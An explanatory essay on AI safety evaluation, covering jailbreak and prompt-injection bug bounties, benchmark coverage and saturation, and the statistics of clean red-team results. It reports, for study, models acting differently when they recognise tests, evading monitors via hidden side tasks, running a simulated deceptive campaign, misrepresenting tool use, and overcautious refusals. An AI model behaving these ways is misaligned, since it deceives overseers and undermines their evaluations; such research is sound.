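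The 50% rule keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attacker emails 10,000 people a hidden instruction that works 10% of the time, and every recipient's agent reads it, the attacker will hijack about 1,000 agents. The rule is also imprecise, because the launch announcement doesn't say how many trials a bug hunter must run. In 20 trials, an attack that works 40% of the time on average has about a one in four chance of succeeding at least ten times, which would meet the 50% threshold.

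*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high. But it also quotes more detailed rules that let OpenAI accept less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the hunter can show they are not a fluke, so the company may apply the threshold loosely. According to the post, the programme had paid only six rewards since it began, and the recent average was $250, the minimum. The post dates the start to July 2025, eight months before the public launch. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are fairly robust, but too few hunters or strict grading would produce the same figures. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many reports it rejected and why.

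OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, here a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten fixed questions about biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work from a fresh chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned a later version of this bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

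OpenAI made jailbreaks that unlock weapons advice suitable for a bounty by choosing the questions, fixing the starting conditions and deciding in advance what counted as success, much as BBQ did for social bias. Such a jailbreak is no more a discrete bug than one that unlocks insults. OpenAI did this work because it considered the danger grave, which supports the view that companies spend money where they expect the most damage. But the biology bounty also weakens the argument that problems with a model's answers are generally unsuitable for bounties. A company that took emotional dependence as seriously could pay experts to define a test for it, although a test that required months of conversation would cost far more to run.

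### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to email reports of these to a separate address. Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through restricted programmes, with rising rewards. The Effective Altruism Forum post gives a maximum of $15,000 in August 2024, and Anthropic's *testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* lists a maximum of $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By 2026, according to the post, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that unlocked a fixed set of harmful biological questions. This bounty also required an application or invitation and a non-disclosure agreement.

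Google's AI programme excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, in which a model does something other than what its developer intended. It also excludes prompt injections that only change what the model writes. The hunter with the calendar invitation would still get paid, because her attack changes somebody else's account. Google asks people to report problems with content through the feedback tools in its products and to include details such as the model and the context.

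All three companies therefore pay the public to report attacks that steal data or hijack an account. They send most complaints about a model's answers to a form, a feedback button or an email address that offers no set reward. When OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of harmful answers, they mostly pay selected people to test whether a model gives weapons advice.

### A hunter's choice

In an invented example, a freelance hunter is choosing between two projects. The first is to spend 40 hours looking for a way to hijack an agent, with a 30% chance of earning $5,000. Her expected pay is 0.3 × $5,000 / 40, or $37.50 an hour. The second is to spend 200 hours documenting how a chatbot's flattery harms people over several months. She has an 80% chance of producing sound evidence, but even then there is only a 5% chance that the company will accept her report. If it pays the same $5,000, her expected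 pay is 0.8 × 0.05 × $5,000 / 200, or $1 an hour.

The $5,000 is plausible for a skilled hunter at a generous company. Google's first live hacking event for AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025 for invited researchers, drew more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 a report. But OpenAI's safety bounty pays $250 on average, and at that rate the hunt for a hijack would bring in less than $2 an hour.

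Widening the scope would not be enough to make the flattery project pay as well as the other one. Even if the company were certain to accept sound evidence about flattery, the project would pay only $20 an hour because it takes so long. To match the other project, the reward would have to rise to $9,375 if acceptance were certain, or to $187,500 if the chance of acceptance stayed at 5%. The larger figure is more than the $172,000 that OpenAI now offers, with bonuses, for an exceptional security flaw.

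A hunter who comes second gets nothing, so competition could push hunters towards neglected harms. In this example, though, rivals would have to cut the hunter's chance of a reward for the hijack from 30% to 0.8% before flattery paid equally well. The researchers in Mosk's study also seem to have responded to competition by switching to other products rather than to other kinds of flaw.

Money isn't the only motive. Academics study flattery because they can publish the results, and many people post jailbreaks online for fun. The calculation applies to people who hunt bugs for a living, whose skills companies most want.

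### Whether a bounty is the right tool

OpenAI has defended its exclusions since it opened its first bounty in 2023, when it said that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In its older rules, Google made the related point that the risk of abuse is often inherent to a useful feature, which the company should protect rather than switch off.

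A bounty works because the company can check a report quickly and gets something it can repair, which is a good argument against paying for every complaint about a model's answers. Checking is already a burden when the flaws are conventional. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). An engineer can dismiss a bogus software bug by running the code, but a psychologist might need a week to dismiss a bogus study of a model's flattery.

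However, companies have run bounties for harms that no single output reveals. In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for evidence of bias in its image-cropping algorithm and gave entrants the code and a scoring scheme. The winner used computer-generated faces to show that the algorithm favoured people who looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. More recently, the travel company Skyscanner has given hunters an example query for testing its AI for bias. Under its abuse rules, Google accepted reports of techniques for distorting a business's Google Maps rating with large numbers of undetected fake reviews, but not reports that a particular business's ratings looked fake.

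Hunters can demonstrate all of these harms quickly on a system they can query repeatedly. The examples show that a bounty can cover statistical and cumulative harms, which weakens the case for excluding biased advice. They give much less reason to think a bounty could cover harms that depend on how a person changes over months.

Other researchers would leave bounties roughly as they are and build separate channels for AI flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies adopt standard reports, protect good-faith researchers from legal action and pass reports on to other companies affected by the same flaw. Sharing reports matters because many products run on another company's model. A travel company that rents its chatbot can't retrain the model behind it, and a bug hunter may not know whose model it is.

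Eight of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, including OpenAI and GitHub, already sent AI problems to a separate form or address that offered no reward. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track trends in these reports and share data with outsiders, so that somebody can notice when hundreds of minor complaints describe the same problem. That would suit gradual harms better than judging each report by itself, but it still relies on users recognising that something is wrong.

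For slow harms, paying hunters by the hour may be simpler than paying for results. At $37.50 an hour, 200 hours would cost $7,500, the same as the top reward in OpenAI's safety bounty. The company would bear the risk that a hunter found nothing, and she would have no reason to drop the subject after the first week.

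## What safety benchmarks cover and what saturation hides

The people who build a safety benchmark choose its questions once, and every developer who runs it afterwards uses those questions, whereas a bug bounty hunter can change targets every week. Many benchmarks are public, so outsiders can count the harms that researchers have thought worth testing.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks in their review into four groups, based on whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it from evidence. The groups are modelled on former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's "known unknowns".

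| What the benchmark tests | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined risks, with the triggers fixed in advance | 170 | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
| New instances of risks that researchers already understand | 33 | GPTFuzz, which generates new variants of jailbreak prompts |
| Documented problems that researchers rarely treat as safety issues | 5 | CARNOVEL, which tests driving systems on unfamiliar roads |
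| Unforeseen behaviour | 2 | LLMArena, in which several models play games together |

The top two rows account for 203 of the 210 benchmarks, or 97%. GPTFuzz may find new jailbreaks, but its search is still limited to jailbreaks.

Some of this pattern follows from what a benchmark is, so it is weaker evidence of streetlight bias than it looks. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, so somebody has to decide what counts as failure before the test begins. Even the two exceptions that Yu and colleagues count, LLMArena and a 2023 project by Ethan Perez and colleagues, are debatable. In the 2023 project, the researchers named the behaviours they wanted to test and had language models write questions about them in bulk. They did not expect some of these behaviours to get worse in larger models, but any later test for the same behaviours would belong in the top row. A benchmark for unforeseen harms could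 at most fix a situation, leave the outcome open and ask people to look for anything harmful, so its score would depend heavily on who was looking.

The five benchmarks in the third row are better evidence. Researchers have known for years how to test whether a model copes with unfamiliar data or works worse for vulnerable groups, so turning that work into safety tests requires no foresight. The number may be low partly because a review of safety benchmarks might miss teams that study the same problem but call it robustness. The review also counts every benchmark once, however widely it is used. Its figures reflect what researchers publish, which may differ from how testers spend their time.

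Most of these benchmarks also measure harm crudely. Of the 210, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify their scale with something firmer than the designers' judgement, such as earlier research or an industry standard. A pass rate counts an insult and a working recipe for poison as one failure each. It also doesn't reflect how often people make such requests. A model that fails 2% of the prompts in a test will give about 20 harmful answers per million conversations if one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, but about two if only one in 10,000 does.

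Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) include a statement of which risks they leave out. This omission would be the easiest failing to correct, since one sentence is enough to say that a jailbreak test excludes attacks spread over several messages.

### Gaps in six popular benchmarks

In August 2025, Prandi and colleagues published a study of how well popular benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies that the EU Code asks developers to consider. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, had a language model label what each could test, and checked its labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, all of which could help an AI system escape human control.

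The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, supplied 115,700 of the questions, and most of the others came from the bias test BBQ. The rest mainly tested reasoning, common sense or expert knowledge. A history question can't show whether a model would copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues took five of the six benchmarks from the public reports of large developers, but left out the biology tests by the research group SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic both used.

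The zero is a good reason not to treat a high MMLU score as evidence of safety, but it is very weak evidence about what developers test in private. OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4, for example, already covered power-seeking behaviour.

### Testing the risks that the law names

Public tests for loss of control are now easier to find. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four listed risks and used 1,188 items from them to grade 18 models. They ran every item as published but left the results of those runs out of the grades, because models may have memorised public questions. For the grades, they varied each request in four ways, such as changing its wording or tone. They also placed each request in an invented work setting, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish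 the task.

When the researchers counted only a model's worst answer to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Chance alone could produce a drop in this range, even if the models were not sensitive to wording. A model that answers safely 90% of the time, at random, would answer all five versions safely only 59% of the time, a fall of 31 points. A human rater also judged that 17% of the sampled changes had altered the harm that the item tested. The worst-case score is still useful, because an attacker needs only one version to work.

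Seven of the nine developers on the dashboard had their lowest scores on harmful manipulation. Rewriting a test item also changed the harm most often for this risk, so the low scores may partly reflect how hard it is to write test items for manipulation.

Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers about the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small and the volunteers rated their own understanding, but the result is some direct evidence that people read safety results too broadly. The dashboard has no row for discrimination or emotional dependence, because the Code's fixed list doesn't include them.

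Even a listed risk may get a narrow test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's safety framework, which lists MASK as an example of a benchmark the developer may use for loss of control. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Dishonesty would make a model harder to control, but a model that never lies in conversation could still disable a monitor.

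Other tests come closer to measuring the abilities missing from the six benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes tests of whether the model can complete a hidden side task without being detected. Anthropic found that the model was among the most capable at this of those it had tested.

For automated AI research, outside testers have had to go beyond benchmarks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) used 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and a few tasks of its own. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on what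 Anthropic had told it and on one difficult task, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. Within about a year of Prandi and colleagues' finding, skilled outsiders were testing this ability and already lacked hard enough tasks.

### When a benchmark stops telling models apart

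*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are alike but could still rise, the benchmark has only stagnated. This could happen if every model is stuck at 40%, or if the marking scheme rejects correct answers.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index based on the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅. For a test with *n* questions, they estimate the noise in the gap between the two scores as

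SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

and define the index as

*S* = exp[−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²].

The index is 1 if the five models tie, and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. A value of at least 0.7 means high saturation, and at least 0.9 means very high saturation. The researchers applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, chosen largely from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 with very high saturation.

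The "nearly half" figure depends on an unusual standard error, which divides by √*n* where the usual formula divides by *n*. A test of 10,000 questions is therefore treated as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best gets 94%. Their index is 0.91, which means very high saturation. With the usual standard error, it would be below 0.001, and the gap would be clearly larger than chance. When the researchers tried other settings, benchmarks kept roughly the same ranking, but fewer than half stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The ranking is therefore more dependable than the count of saturated benchmarks. The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a high value alone can't show whether a benchmark is saturated or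 progress on it has stalled.

The study then tested several supposed protections against saturation. Keeping the questions private, asking for open-ended answers and avoiding templates made no clear difference. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer, but they were also newer. Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Larger and newer benchmarks were also less saturated.

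Some of these findings are weaker than others. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help. The advantage of large benchmarks comes partly from the formula, since more questions mean less noise and so a lower index for the same gap. Age had a modest effect. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five, and the trend was not statistically significant by itself.

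### What a perfect refusal score can mean

Most of the benchmarks in the study test what models can do. If every model gets full marks on a valid arithmetic test, they can do the arithmetic, and testers can retire the test. A perfect score for refusing harmful requests is harder to interpret. The model may be safe against such requests, it may have learned the test during training, or attackers may have moved on to methods that the test doesn't include.

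Testers can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the score falls when they reword the requests, the model probably learned the old wording. If it falls only when a user makes the same request gradually over several messages, the test no longer covers enough kinds of attack. If neither change lowers the score, the model is probably safe against that kind of request, at least when attackers use those methods.

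Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show how much it can matter whether a test uses one message or a conversation. The table gives the share of acceptable responses, first for the model alone and then for the version in Anthropic's chat product, which adds written safety instructions.

| Subject | One message, model alone | Conversation, model alone | One message, chat product | Conversation, chat product |
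|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Elections | 99.7% | 90% | 100% | 88% |

The extra chances to fail in a conversation probably don't explain the self-harm result on their own. If each reply were acceptable 99.3% of the time, independently of the others, a conversation would need about 73 replies before the chance of having no failures fell to 60%. The conversations were also harder, because another Claude model played a user with a persona, aims and tactics specified by Anthropic's experts, and the graders required acceptable behaviour throughout.

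Five recent Claude models all scored between 98.8% and 99.7% on single messages about self-harm. In conversations, the same models scored between 54% and 69%, with margins of error of up to 14 points, so the conversation test can't rank them reliably either. That test has stagnated rather than saturated, because all five models still have plenty of room to improve.

BBQ is only partly saturated. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% on questions whose correct answer is "unknown", but 89.9% on questions whose passage contains the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.6% and 72.4%. A model that always answered "unknown" would get full marks on the first kind of question, so a perfect score there may reflect excessive caution as much as fairness.

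Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state connected an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse. The audit was not a refusal benchmark, so the 43% figure does not carry over to refusal scores. However, rewording a request would not remove this problem if the new version still looked like a test.

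### When a high score is the bad result

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, but saturation removes that reassurance. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that the publicly described benchmarks for biological risk had all rapidly saturated, even those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. These tests leave out many complications of real laboratory work, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could help a novice make a weapon. But the developer can no longer cite the test to show that the model couldn't.

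Researchers can recover some information by looking at individual questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report published in August, used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version, a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

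where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The information that the question provides about ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of getting it right. A question that the model answers correctly 99% of the time provides only about a twenty-fifth as much.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks were no longer informative, but a set of hard ones still separated the models. Recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. An overall score can hide this kind of progress. Suppose a test has 180 easy questions, which every model gets right, and 20 hard ones. If an old model answers two of the hard questions correctly and a new model answers 12, the overall score rises from 91% to 96%, while the score on the hard questions rises from 10% to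 60%.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the method to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, using answers from 192 models. The researchers could predict a model's performance from 1% to 3% of the questions. The other questions might still catch an unusual failure in a future model, but they add little information about the models already tested, so a benchmark's size is a poor guide to its coverage.

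High scores on knowledge tests did not guarantee good laboratory advice either. In a 2025 study, AI models did not make novices more successful at laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

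Anthropic now relies partly on exercises in which experts work with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the November system card. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher danger threshold for biology, but asked what number would have counted as reaching it. Expert exercises are harder to saturate than multiple-choice tests, but outsiders can't tell how close a model came to failing unless the developer defined a failing result in advance.

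A similar problem arose in September, when Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run a simulated influence campaign on social media. The model scored in the range for Anthropic's higher danger level for manipulation, which includes running a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the targets were simulated. Both reasons are sound, but if low scores are treated as reassuring and high scores as inconclusive, the test can never show that a model is dangerous.

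### Safetywashing and what followed

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. General ability and scale often explained high scores on safety benchmarks, according to Prandi and colleagues' summary of this research. For example, a model that knows more will usually repeat fewer popular myths, so it will usually score better on a test of whether models repeat them.

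The research institute Ai2 has since developed a way to check individual questions for this effect. WildJailbreak, one of the benchmarks it examined, contains harmful prompts that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Performance on the harmful prompts was more closely associated with safety, while performance on the harmless ones was more closely associated with general reasoning. A model could therefore raise its average score by reasoning better about harmless requests, without getting better at resisting attacks.

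Safety scores don't always rise with ability, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was better than Opus 5 at coding, mathematics and science but responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often. As an agent, it also refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. These results show that some safety tests measure more than general ability, though small differences between two models can't overturn a correlation found across many.

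### What replaces a worn-out test

Tests of general ability also saturate, and their designers have responded both by making old tests harder and by moving on to new kinds of task. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 retired tests. Five of them have a newer or harder version in current use, such as a harder selection from Humanity's Last Exam. The company has also added a group of tests for office work, which few of the retired tests resemble.

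Recent replacements for older safety tests mostly cover the same harms by harder methods. Anthropic retired a test of influence operations that covered fake accounts and coordinated bots, and replaced it with 16 scenarios, each of which produces ten conversations. The new test includes requests that look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or sorting posts, and counts partial help as a failure. It covers more ground than the old one, but it still tests whether the model will help someone run a deceptive campaign. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) goes beyond earlier biology tests by measuring a model's usefulness as well as its refusals, and most of its 107 tests are private, but it too addresses a risk that was already on every major list.

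New methods sometimes reveal harms related to the ones being tested. When Anthropic's experts read long conversations about eating disorders, they noted whether the model promised to be always available or presented itself as a confidant, since both could encourage dependence on a chatbot. They found less of this than in the previous model, but they described it in prose without scoring it, so nobody can track it across releases as they can a refusal rate.

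These examples are too few to show what happens across the field, but harder versions of old tests are likely because they are easier to make than new tests. A team with a saturated jailbreak test already has a threat model, a scoring guide and subject experts, so it can write 200 harder prompts fairly quickly. To test for dependence, it would first have to decide what counts as dependence and how long to watch for it.

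Whether a saturated test is worth replacing with a harder version depends on why it saturated. If attackers now use methods the test doesn't cover, or the model has memorised it, the team needs new prompts to find out how safe the model is. If the model has become safe against that kind of attack, the team should spend the time on something else. A team that replaces every saturated test without checking the reason will keep testing for the same harms, even after its models have stopped causing them.

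## What a clean test result can prove

A clean result is a test run in which nobody observed a harmful output. How much it proves depends on how likely an unsafe model would be to pass the same test. Testers can often calculate that likelihood before they start, and a team should do so before it retires a test that its models always pass.

### Zero failures in *n* trials

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of some kind of request, and testers send it *n* such requests. The chance of a safe answer to any one of them is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* answers are safe is

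(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1%, 100 requests give a clean result 37% of the time. With 299 requests, the chance falls just below 5%, so a tester who gets 299 safe answers out of 299 can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 requests, and 0.01% takes nearly 30,000.

Medical statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, by which zero failures in *n* trials rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean run rules out failure rates above about 0.6%.

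### How far a clean result should shift the odds

This calculation considers only the unsafe model. A clean result is weak evidence if an acceptable model would have been hardly more likely to produce it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore compares two possibilities. In one, the model is unsafe and fails at rate *p*. In the other, it is acceptable and fails at the lower rate *rp*, where *r* is between 0 and 1. If *r* = 0.5, the acceptable model fails half as often. Dividing the unsafe model's chance of passing all *n* trials by the acceptable model's gives the likelihood ratio

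[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

The tester multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 0.5 halves them, so a tester who began at 50% should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 33%. If *r* = 0, the acceptable model never fails and the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table uses *r* = 0.5.

| Unsafe model's failure rate | Its chance of passing 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds |
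|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 1,386 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 13,862 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 138,629 |

The top row supports people who defend safety benchmarks. If an unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence by normal standards. Kaur therefore argues that critics go too far when they call such benchmarks nearly worthless. But if an unsafe model would fail on only 0.1% of prompts, the same clean run multiplies the odds by 0.77, so a tester who started out thinking the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should lower that only to about 44%.

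Kaur also calculates that at a 1% rate, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the acceptable model. The unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable one two or three times, so even a single failure favours the acceptable model by a factor of nearly seven.

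For very rare harms, the number of prompts testers can run limits what a clean result can prove. Kaur sets that number at 100,000. Suppose that in a test of that size the unsafe model fails 1.4 times on average and the acceptable model 0.7 times. Their chances of passing are about 25% and 50%, so a clean result only halves the odds that a model is unsafe. If both failure rates are proportionally lower, a clean result changes the odds less. In general, let *n* be the number of prompts, *p* the unsafe model's failure rate, and *r* the acceptable model's failure rate divided by *p*. For a clean result to at least halve the odds, *np*(1 − *r*) must be at least 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

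Kaur's limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about cost, and a million prompts would lower the boundary to 1.4 in a million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million past conversations, so automated tests can already exceed that limit, though human experts can't come close to it.

Failure rates this low matter because so many people use the largest systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week and one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, there would be 12,000 harmful conversations a week. A model with that failure rate would pass a 520-prompt test 99.5% of the time. Both assumptions are invented for illustration, and how serious the harm was would depend greatly on whether the conversations contained rude remarks or working instructions to make a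 pathogen.

### Independent trials and realistic prompts

The formulas assume independent trials, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others, so the later prompts add little evidence. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. A clean run then rules out rates above roughly 1.1% instead of 0.57%.

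Testers can also overcount their trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the first attempt revealed.

What a clean result can prove about an agent also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Testers sometimes divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent several times from each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones, where the agent has failed all ten attempts at each. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in use before testers could no longer say, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the number is at least 169. If the agent keeps its progress,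 the number falls to 10, because it no longer needs four successes in a row. Both figures assume that the agent won't do better in use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test can't check.

The test prompts must also resemble the ones the model will receive in use. Unless there is reason to think the model treats both alike, a clean test result puts no limit on its failure rate in use. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and attackers may write prompts much more like the benchmarks.

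OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by replaying real conversations. Its researchers remove the old model's last reply, have the new model write one, and count the bad replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this method on several releases of GPT-5 models. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

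The replays also reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 labelled traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but it labelled only about 5% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the rate for real traffic.

The method can still be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. According to OpenAI, the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

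### Rare harms and harms the judge cannot recognise

The last assumption is that the judge can recognise the harm. If the judge catches a share *s* of harmful answers, testers observe failures at the rate *sp*, and the chance of a clean result becomes (1 − *sp*)^*n*. The table shows how many clean trials would rule out a true failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

| Share of harmful answers the judge catches | Clean trials needed |
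|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 10% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 29,956 |
| None | No number is enough |

A rare harm on the test list and a harm that the judge can't recognise can both produce a clean result, but they need different remedies. If the harm is rare and the judge is good, testers can run more trials or make each trial more informative. If the judge never recognises the harm, *s* is zero and the chance of a clean result is 100% for any number of trials *n*, so more trials make the result look more convincing without making detection more likely.

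Williams and colleagues divide the problem similarly. They write that once the conversations are realistic, the remaining issues are sample size and how sensitive the auditing is. Raising the share of failures a judge catches from 10% to 50% helps as much as running five times as many trials.

Clean results are strong evidence about a common harm only if the judge can recognise that harm. A judge who reads one reply at a time could approve a million replies without noticing a small bias in hiring advice, or slight flattery in a third of all conversations.

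### When a sharper test beats a larger one

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to skilled red teams, which do more than send prompts from a fixed list. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a testing procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. These replace *p* and *rp* in the formula, so a single failed attack campaign gives a ratio of (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

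In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%, the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five independent failed campaigns would cut the odds less than eightfold. If it succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would not change the odds, however high its attack success rate.

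Testers can estimate *q*₁ by running the procedure on a model known to be dangerous, such as one without safety training. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their tests perform on them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because testers must first establish that a model is acceptable.

Researchers can also learn more from each sample when the harm is rare but the judge can recognise it. This matters because testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% when each was sent once to 74% when each was sent 10,000 times. Some of the flagged answers may be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flags one safe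 answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests after that many tries. But the same judge flagged only 18% of requests for another model, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase.

Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so 10% of the time. In 500 tries, the original would probably give no harmful answers, while the altered model would give about 50. If each of those answers is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model, the researchers count it as a thousandth of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 tries, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times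 fewer samples. Researchers can only use it if they have access to the model's internals.

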